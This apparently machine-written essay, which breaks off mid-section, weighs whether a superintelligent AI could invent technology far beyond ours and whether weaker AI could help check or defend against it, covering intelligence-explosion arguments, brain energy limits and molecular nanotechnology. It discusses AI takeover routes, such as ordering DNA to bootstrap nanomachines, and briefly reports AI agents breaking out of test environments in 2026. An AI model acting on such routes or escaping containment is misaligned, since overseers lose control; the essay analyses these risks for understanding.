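# Could a superintelligent AI design technology far beyond ours, and could weaker AI help people contain it?

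## What is being claimed, and why do the two questions belong together?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science and engineering. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about what would happen if someone built one. Much of the argument is about whether such a system could design machines, materials and weapons well beyond the reach of human engineers, and whether people could still control it once it had.

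Some researchers claim that a superintelligence would out-invent people so thoroughly and so soon that no one could contain it. Some of their opponents think that physics, the difficulty of search and the need for experiments would slow invention. Others accept that the stronger system would be the better inventor, but expect weaker AI systems to help people check its work and defend against it.

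Both sides argue about the capability gap, which is how much more able the stronger system is than the people and AI systems that watch or oppose it, and about verification, which is checking whether a proposed answer or design is right rather than generating it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. Engineering designs are seldom that easy to check. For example, nobody can tell that a new drug is safe by reading its formula.

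Whether training would give a superintelligence harmful goals is a separate dispute. Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, lists three open questions in its critique of a recent book on the subject: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. An AI's ability to invent technology affects its chances of success whatever its goals are, and it matters just as much if the AI obeys a dangerous owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk, alongside destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

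### From intelligence to loss of control in five steps

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Later writers build on the version by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would bring "an explosive development in science". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then argued that a machine far surpassing every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could in turn design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. He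 asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument its fullest recent form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and Soares is its president. Put together from Good's paper, the book and Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, the reasoning runs as follows:

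1. Intelligence is what makes technology.
2. AI need not stop at the human level.
3. The laws of physics permit technology far better than ours.
4. A designer much better than people would reach that technology quickly.
5. People who lack the technology cannot contain whoever holds it.

The conclusion needs all five, and the support for them is uneven.

The book links intelligence to technology by comparing species. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes intelligence as the special power that made humans dominant on Earth, and a *Book Review* quotes the book's line that humans walked on the Moon before any other species mastered fire. The link is hard to dispute when comparing humans with chimpanzees, but it is weaker within human history. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people now and no rockets, so accumulated knowledge,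 large populations and industry must explain a great deal of the difference. An AI trained on human writing would inherit the knowledge but not automatically the industry.

The least contested of the five claims is that AI need not stop at the human level. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* finds no principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person. MIRI notes that once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people can. *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes, opens its list of dangers with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself.

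Yudkowsky also argues that a superhuman mind could learn from far fewer observations than people need. Each bit of information that the learner could not already predict can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so forty such bits, the answers to forty well-chosen yes-or-no questions, could pick one hypothesis out of about a trillion equally likely ones. This is the limit for the best possible learner, and it doesn't cover how to find the forty questions or how long the experiments to answer them would take. AlphaZero didn't have to wait for slow experiments, because the rules of Go fit inside the computer and a practice game takes very little time.

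Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that known physical laws permit machines to exceed brains at predicting the world and steering it. That is a claim about minds, and the claim that the same laws permit far better engines, medicines or weapons is a separate one that needs evidence field by field. Technology could be far better than ours and still have limits. They expect an intelligence explosion to run into physical limits and peter out, and compare it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. Their definition of superintelligence also leaves out problems with no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, where no mind could beat a careful child.

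The argument is weakest in its claim that a better designer would get there quickly, because that is a prediction about timing. According to the book, it is fairly safe to predict that someone will eventually do something that looks possible under the laws of physics, but predicting when has historically been much harder. Good's feedback loop gives some reason to expect speed, but it concerns only design. Building takes materials, instruments, factories and usually some failed prototypes, and an AI that could design but not build would depend on people for all of it.

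Yudkowsky tries to close this gap with his second point in *AGI Ruin*. He holds that a mind with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers, given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" (such as an internet connection), would not find it difficult to reach overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build products by placing molecules precisely, which would free an AI from human factories. He offers it as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, though its feasibility is disputed. If "sufficiently high" assumes enough capability, the conclusion follows almost by definition. The open question is then how much capability is enough, and whether any real system would have it before people could react.

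The last step mostly rests on comparisons. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that people could no more use the kind of machine Good described as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies we would struggle to imagine, and would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world. The host compared this to an army with guns meeting an army with swords.

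These comparisons all assume an enormous gap. An AI only slightly better than the best human engineers would mostly work with principles that people already understand, and it might be badly short of laboratories and chips. Yudkowsky and Soares think these limits would not save us. In a story in their book, as AI Frontiers recounts it, an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" could win because it copies itself almost instantly, thinks faster and never rests, while a human adult takes some twenty years to raise. These are serious advantages, but defenders can copy their AI systems too, so the outcome would depend a good deal on who had more computers.

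### Checking and defending

Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out that condition when they quote him. He was already thinking of using a machine's intelligence to control machines. The modern proposal replaces the docile superintelligence with weaker AI systems that people have better reason to trust, and it comes in two forms that writers often fail to distinguish.

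One way to use weaker AI is to have it help people check the strong system's work. The strong system proposes a proof, a program or a reactor design, and people use weaker AI systems to decide whether to accept it before anyone acts on it. This works only if checking work stays easier than producing it, even when the strong system is far more capable than the checker, and only if the strong system's work actually goes through the check. In chess, a modest program that could never beat Stockfish, the strongest engine, can still confirm a forced checkmate in three moves once Stockfish has shown it, but it can't tell whether Stockfish's quiet pawn move on turn twelve was sound.

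In the other form, the weaker AI is a defender. The strong system may have escaped or belong to someone hostile, and the weaker ones must protect computer networks, hospitals and power stations against whatever it does. A defender need not understand the attacker's designs, just as good air filters stop a virus that nobody has identified. But its defences have to work everywhere, and it can't send a dangerous design back for revision.

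Success at one job therefore doesn't guarantee success at the other, but the two are connected. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued the defender's side in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI systems take over. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a critical commentary on that reply, reports that he went through the tools the AI systems would have (biotechnology, hacking, persuasion) and judged the outcome "far from a slam dunk", largely because defensive technology would improve as well. The commentary answers that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people can name. That may be true, but the same answer could be given to any proposed defence, so it is hard to weigh. The commentary's other objection is stronger. In the scenario, AI also produces the defensive technology, and all the best AI systems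 belong to one coalition, so they could decline to supply whatever would stop them. People who rely on the strongest AI for their defences would therefore still need a checker.

It therefore makes sense to ask how large and how sudden the lead in design would be before asking whether weaker AI could help. If the lead is small and grows slowly, checkers can follow most of the reasoning, and defenders can use more factories and computers to make up for having less insight. But if a large lead opens in weeks, they face machines built on the principles Good declined to guess at, and have no time to study them.

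### Hotz and Yudkowsky, August 2023

On 15 August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, for ninety minutes on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz accepted at the start that AI could improve itself and that a highly intelligent system might have almost any goal. But he refused to believe that an AI could explode in intelligence inside a server farm and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots. He called that an extraordinary claim and wanted extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that disaster didn't require any particular rate of progress, only a large enough gap between AI and humans.

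Hotz kept returning to timing and Yudkowsky kept asking why it mattered, and they never really got past this. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, explains more plainly than Hotz did that if progress is slow enough, people will have AI systems of their own and can defend themselves. Yudkowsky answered that if people are planets, some AI systems are moons that can help them, but others will be suns that work together, and no number of moons and planets outweighs a sun. He made the same point with chess. Hotz thought the crowd of internet users who lost a famous game to Garry Kasparov would have won with more practice. Yudkowsky said no set of humans, even with unlimited practice, could beat Stockfish 15. He is right about chess, but both sides in chess start with equal pieces. A strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one, and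 people would also start a conflict with AI with a material advantage, because they would hold nearly all the factories.

The next day Hotz published his side of it. He insisted that search and optimisation "are not magic, they are just hard", and estimated how long machines would take to match humanity's combined computing power. He put all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a thousand billion billion calculations a second) and all human brains together at 160,000, a gap that takes about sixteen doublings to close. He assumed one doubling every four years, which gives about 64 years. The estimate depends almost entirely on the doubling time, and at one year per doubling it falls to 16 years. During the debate, Yudkowsky had objected that adding up human brains is misleading because people combine their thinking so poorly.

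Hotz also argued that superintelligent systems would not work together. He had in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent systems would find a way to cooperate in it. Hotz was "99% sure" that complex real-world systems with limited time could not. If he is right, people might play hostile AI systems off against one another. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a commentary, discusses this possibility. But a single round between strangers is a poor model of systems that deal with each other for months, and people often cooperate without proof of each other's intentions. The cyberattacks of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and acted together, also count against the strong form of his claim, though cooperation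 is easier for agents from one company than for rivals with different goals.

### Where the critics get off

The online companion to the book's chapter *We'd Lose* lists three anticipated objections: that the technology the book imagines is impossible, that an AI is stuck inside a computer, and that a decisive lead would take a long time to develop. The best-known critics mostly accept the first three steps of the argument and dispute the last two.

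- Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects step 4: in 2008 he attacked as "thinkism" the idea that faster thinking alone would produce faster science and technology.
- The economist Robin Hanson also rejects step 4, and in the long exchange published by Hanson and Yudkowsky he disputes that an AI would improve itself "very quickly".
- Hotz rejects step 4 because search is hard and growth gradual, and step 5 because people would have AI too.
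- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, rejects the suddenness in step 4 and doubts that weaker systems would be as helpless as step 5 requires.
- Buterin rejects step 5: he thinks defensive technology could hold even against a superintelligence.

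## How much better than ours could technology be under known physics?

Nobody can list a superintelligence's inventions in advance, but people can ask what known physics would let it build. The usual method is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a future technology could do. The result is a lower limit on what is possible. If a design breaks no physical law and leaves wide margins for its author's mistakes, something at least that good is possible, and a better designer might find something better. The method doesn't show how to build the technology or when it will arrive.

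### Rockets, satellites and star probes

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for rockets in 1903. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass with its tanks full and empty. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Liquid hydrogen burning with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh about twelve times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but not hopeless. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres a second, which is generous for gunpowder, the ratio rises to about 270, and the engine, shell and cargo would have to make up less than half a per cent of the launch weight. Tsiolkovsky concluded, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, that liquid fuels, unlike gunpowder,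 were powerful enough for a rocket to escape the Earth.

Arthur C. Clarke, later famous as a novelist, described communications satellites in geostationary orbit about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so appears fixed in the sky. Three of them, evenly spaced, can relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. Clarke got the orbit right but wrongly pictured the satellites as space stations with crews.

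Both examples come from *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch chose them to support its argument, and it admits that the record might look much worse if anyone could count the failures. The examples also had an advantage over most futuristic designs, because each needed only one well-tested equation and a few numbers that people had already measured.

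Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. They started from a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, which would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local material and send them onward. They added a procedure for taking planets apart and worked through the physics. The energy and speeds in the plan are textbook physics, but nobody has yet seen a machine copy itself from raw rock, and the only known self-copying machines are living things.

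Epoch's complaint is that people arguing about AI rarely do even this much. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, has written that a year or two after superhuman AI systems start inventing, they will likely have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would get much better very quickly once it automates AI research. But that is only half of the argument. The other half is how hard the particular technologies are, and hardly anyone has studied it. Epoch proposes doing so in three steps:

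1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

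To address the objection that people can't model a mind far better than their own, Epoch models a weaker one. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the top human experts, could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion much smarter ones surely could too. This reasoning is sound, but if the billion expert-level systems failed, a smarter system might still succeed, and people would have learned only which extra ability it needed.

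### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Physics also sets upper limits on technology. People arguing about AI most often cite the limit set by the energy that computing requires, because it seems relevant to how far a machine could outthink a brain.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures every second at that minimum.

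Whether the brain is close to the limit depends on how much computing it gets for that energy. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. He estimated how many simple arithmetical operations a second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

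Dividing the energy budget by these figures gives the number of erasures the energy would allow per operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, is included for comparison.

| | Operations per second | Power | Erasures affordable per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10¹³ | 20 W | 700 million |
| Brain, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 20 W | 7 million |
| Brain, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 70,000 |
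| H100 chip | about 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 240 million |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as the chip. How far the brain is from the physical limit depends on how many erasures an operation needs, and estimates of that number differ by a factor of many thousands.

Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the physical minimum. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size, and gives three reasons. First, a switch that uses only Landauer's minimum energy gives the wrong answer half the time, and a reliable one needs about fifty times as much. Second, synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, compute with analogue signals, whose strength depends on how many charged particles cross. Noise blurs the count, so eight-bit precision takes about 100,000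 particles. Third, brains consist mostly of wiring, which loses energy along every nanometre. Cannell estimates the minimum power at up to a watt for the wiring and the same again for the synapses, while the brain uses about 10 watts.

Whether he is right affects how fast an intelligence explosion could go. If the brain uses a million times more energy than the limit requires, computer hardware could go on improving a millionfold after AI reached the human level, but if the brain is close to the limit, human-level AI would already have used up most of that room. Hotz drew a similar lesson after his debate with Yudkowsky, writing that the brain seems "pretty close to the Landauer limit" because evolution optimises brutally for efficiency. He put silicon chips 10 to 10,000 times above the limit. But his own total for all human brains, 160,000 zettaflops, is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second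 for each person. At that rate, 20 watts is enough for some 300,000 erasures per operation, so the brain is near the limit only if each operation needs nearly all of those erasures.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that the laws of physics require none of this energy use. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and then discarding them takes about 16 erasures, or 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue method. Moving a bit also requires no energy in principle, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. By this count, the brain uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy on the middle estimate.

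Physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed also expect a large gap. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon, the long fibre that carries its signals (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

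Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional computers, which erase bits as they go, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. This removes much of the disagreement. The law itself leaves a great deal of room for improvement, but Cannell argues that engineers don't know how to use most of it. To get below Landauer's bound, they would need reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so don't have to use the energy that erasing it requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such machines, estimated that the world had spent tens of millions of dollars on them over several decades, compared with trillions on ordinary computing. Because so little work has gone into reversible computers, the lack of a practical one is weak evidence that a much better engineer couldn't build one.

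Even if Cannell is right about energy, a machine could still be far larger or faster than a brain. The brain evolved to run on the food its owner could catch or gather, but a data centre can draw far more power. A gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would run fifty million 20-watt brains. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, both roughly a million times slower than in a chip. By Cannell's figures, a machine built like a brain but running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, as much as an electric shower. At a million times the speed it would need 10 megawatts, and if it were still the size of a brain it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. It would therefore have to be larger, so its signals would have further to travel.

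Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be about as thin as they can get, but a designer could use something other than nerve fibres. The energy limit also applies only to the operations a program performs, and a better program needs fewer of them. For example, a phone can now beat any human at chess on a few watts.

### Drexler's factories

We can infer little from a limit on computing about how good machines, medicines or weapons could be. Most of the argument about those has been over molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's usual example. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. His *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced them with something closer to a factory, with machinery fixed in place, and Drexler considers this later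 analysis more certain.

Open Philanthropy's review of the subject lists the performance that *Nanosystems* claims. Each device would place reactive molecules with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. Together the devices would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and a factory could build another factory in the same time. Its products would include materials about 25 times as strong as the best steel and computers that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.

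These figures imply about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel, with hardly any mistakes. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a device that placed one atom at a time, a million times a second, would place 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds. The logic gates would use less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, which is below Landauer's bound, so they would have to be reversible.

The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pushing molecules together at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules mix in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. In mechanosynthesis, a machine lines up a tool, which has a reactive atom or fragment at its tip, with the target. Pushing the two together shrinks the energy barrier between them until it vanishes, so the bond forms without any heat. Pulling the tool away afterward is awkward, because the atom or fragment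 is still bonded to it. The designer must choose the bonds so that the one to the tool breaks and the one to the surface holds.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought that this could never work. He wrote in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to hold them all and too sticky to release them. Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed fingers. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like enzymes or ribosomes. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins.)

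Smalley conceded little by this, because enzymes need water, and he asked how a machine that works in water could make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning machinery (the exchange is printed in Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). That meets the objection about water, but it means Drexler can no longer use biology as evidence, because no living thing makes its parts this way.

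The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but judged that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy thought the Royal Society had mainly considered the early assemblers, so the criticism may not apply to the factories. Open Philanthropy concluded that there was no scientific consensus, though the people it interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle.

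### From simulations to real atoms

For a long time, almost all the evidence came from calculation. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build things from diamond and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of its work was theoretical. In one study, the group simulated a tool that was meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Four times out of five, the pair came away with the tool instead of staying on the surface. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool succeeded every time, but the group had no experiment to show which result was right.

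The collaboration's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image atom by atom, and without an image nobody can tell whether an atom has gone where it should. The team switched to silicon and used a probe to flip atoms back and forth. By 2023 the field looked almost abandoned, and nobody had deposited even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

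It has since revived at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle have co-written some of its papers. The company works with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and senses it through a tiny electric current. Researchers usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, which makes controlled chemistry very difficult.

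CBN's researchers reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. They scatter tall molecules over a surface and move a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the chip. They then use the same molecules as tools to build on the chip. Each molecule has a rigid cage of atoms, three legs that grip the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by an iodine atom. A voltage pulse removes the iodine and leaves the carbon very reactive.

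In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon. They moved the chip and the molecule together in steps of 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) and took a new image after each attempt. They applied no voltage during the reaction, so the motion alone had to drive it. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

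In May 2026 the company reported building carbon structures two atoms at a time (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team covered a silicon chip with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms at each spot where they wanted carbon, and pressed a pair of carbon atoms into the gap. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in an X. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. Making two such chains side by side was harder, and the last step worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

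In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. It left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately. They shortened its legs and replaced one germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvins (about −196 °C).

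These experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. A single small tool can put carbon where its operator wants it without other tools holding the neighbouring atoms, because the crystal holds them in place. But Smalley was right that the surroundings matter. Cowie and colleagues write that control depends as much on preparing the site as on choosing the tool.

They are still very far from *Nanosystems*. At 93% a step, nine placements in a row all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Blue and colleagues did remove stray silicon atoms from the surface, which is a start on correcting errors. The work also happens in an ultra-high vacuum, mostly at 4 kelvins, with one tool at a time and a pause to look after each push. Automation could make it less laborious. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom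 by Atom* (September 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Even so, going from 18 atoms to 10²⁵ would take a completely different kind of machine, which has been proposed but not built.

### Could such machines live in the open?

Yudkowsky's scenario requires more than a factory. He has described "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that would run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world on the wind and enter people's bloodstreams. These machines would have to do their chemistry in warm, wet and dirty conditions.

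Critics who know chemistry think it rules out cell-sized machines that build diamond one atom at a time. The work takes molecular fragments so reactive that they would react with water, air and any enzyme-like machinery nearby, so it needs a high vacuum. That would be hard to maintain in a machine the size of a cell, because gas would leak in as raw materials constantly entered and waste left. Without a liquid inside, the machine's small parts would stick to one another. A rigid arm also can't do everything an enzyme does, because enzymes work by changing shape, and anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature. The critics add that living things already use minerals such as silica where stiffness helps, and that evolution has had billions of years to produce something better.

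These objections are strong against a free-living diamond microbe but much weaker against a factory. A factory can have vacuum pumps, refrigerators and a power supply, as every chip plant does. An AI could also use living cells to gather material and multiply, and dry machinery to make the few products that cells can't. The objection from evolution is weaker still. Evolution never made a jet engine or a computer chip, so its failure to make something is poor evidence that the thing is impossible.

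Yudkowsky argues that physics permits machines far tougher than cells, which could tear cells apart, because some chemical bonds are much stronger than the forces that hold proteins in shape. In diamond, every atom is joined to its neighbours by covalent bonds, which are very strong and form when atoms share electrons. A protein is a long chain that folds up, and much weaker forces, which he compares to static cling, hold the folds in place. He thinks evolution couldn't produce the tougher machines because it works by small mutations, which can adjust weakly bonded structures much more easily than strongly bonded ones.

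A physicist who simulates crystals objected that this badly undersells biology. The chain of a protein is itself covalent, and so are some of the links between its folds. Many proteins that unfold when heated refold as they cool. Enzymes need flexibility to work, so a stiffer material isn't always better. Yudkowsky defended the phrase as a simplification for a general audience. He is right that diamond is stronger than protein, and nobody in the argument disputed it. But a self-copying machine mainly lacks a way to collect its materials, power itself and build all its own parts, and a strong shell helps with none of these. The smallpox virus killed people for centuries without being stronger than a cell, so a weapon doesn't need that strength either.

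### What cells already prove

Living things show that some of what Drexler proposed is possible, including tiny machines that copy themselves. Every living thing contains ribosomes, which are programmable molecular machines. A ribosome reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the order the message specifies, at room temperature and in water. Bacteria copy themselves completely, and algae do so using sunlight, air, water and a few minerals.

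| | Living cells | CBN's experiments | *Nanosystems* design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it builds with | Proteins, sugars, fats, some minerals | Carbon pairs on silicon | Diamond-like solids |
| Where it works | Water, at ordinary temperatures | Vacuum, mostly at 4 kelvins | Inside a sealed factory |
| Speed of one assembler | About 20 amino acids a second | One placement at a time, with an image after each push | Over a million operations a second |
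| Time to copy itself | 20 minutes for a fast bacterium | Cannot | Under three hours |

A fast bacterium copies itself about eight times as quickly as Drexler's factory would. The factory's advantages would be in strength, computing, the speed of each device and the range of things it could make, but cells are no evidence that any of these advantages is possible. Redesigned organisms fall somewhere between cells and the factory. They would use machinery that certainly works, in combinations that evolution never tried, and an AI that was good enough at biology could do great harm with them even if *Nanosystems* were entirely wrong.

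Yudkowsky's route to nanotechnology starts with biology too. In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, mixes the proteins to form something like an artificial ribosome, uses that to build a second generation of machines, and eventually builds with diamond. Drexler also prefers to start with soft biological materials. Richard Jones, a physicist and longtime critic of Drexler's ideas, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from the soft machines to the hard ones. Cells show that the first stage can work, but nobody has built the later stages. CBN's results come from the other route, which starts in a laboratory with vacuum chambers and cryogenic cooling.

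## What has AI designed so far that human engineers had not?

Known physics allows technology well beyond today's, but we can't tell from physics alone whether an AI could design it. The best evidence is what AI has already designed. Since the 1990s, long before large language models, software has produced working hardware that no person designed. In nearly every case, the software needed a quick way to test whether a design was good.

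### A circuit and an antenna

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design the wiring of a reconfigurable chip. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by scoring a batch of random designs, keeping the best, mixing and slightly altering them to make the next batch, and repeating. Thompson scored each design by loading it onto a real chip and measuring how it performed, whereas most engineers would have used a simulator.

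The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. An engineer would normally include a clock, a steady pulse for timing the signal. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), after thousands of generations Thompson had a circuit that did the job with no clock and no outside components. It was also very hard to understand. Only some of the hundred available cells mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the others, yet fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They presumably affected their neighbours through the silicon, by some electrical effect that engineers try to suppress. The algorithm selected circuits only by their measured score, so it did not rule out ones that used this effect.

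People struggled to explain this design even though no intelligence went into it, so a design's strangeness is weak evidence that its designer was clever. A design may be strange only because the search that produced it did not follow the practices that keep human designs understandable, such as dividing a circuit into parts that each do one job.

NASA's evolved antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites, is easier to compare with human work because a contractor had already designed one by hand. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms. One built up the antenna from branching instructions, and the other adjusted a list of numbers that described its shape. The team made the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the contractor's. The first round of design took the software about 10 hours, according to SpaceNews.

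Then the planned orbit changed, which changed the antenna's requirements. The engineers rewrote the scoring rule and changed little else, and within a month they had designed, built and tested two new prototypes. One of the new designs flew in March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes these antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The engineers had chosen the basic form, a single wire, and the software determined how to bend it.

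### Designs that a simulator can score

Radio chips contain passive parts, which are metal shapes that filter, split or combine signals without amplifying them. Engineers traditionally choose these shapes from textbook templates, each with one function. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) describes a newer method called inverse design. The engineer specifies what the part should do, and an optimiser fills in a grid of tiny squares, rather like a QR code, until the pattern does it.

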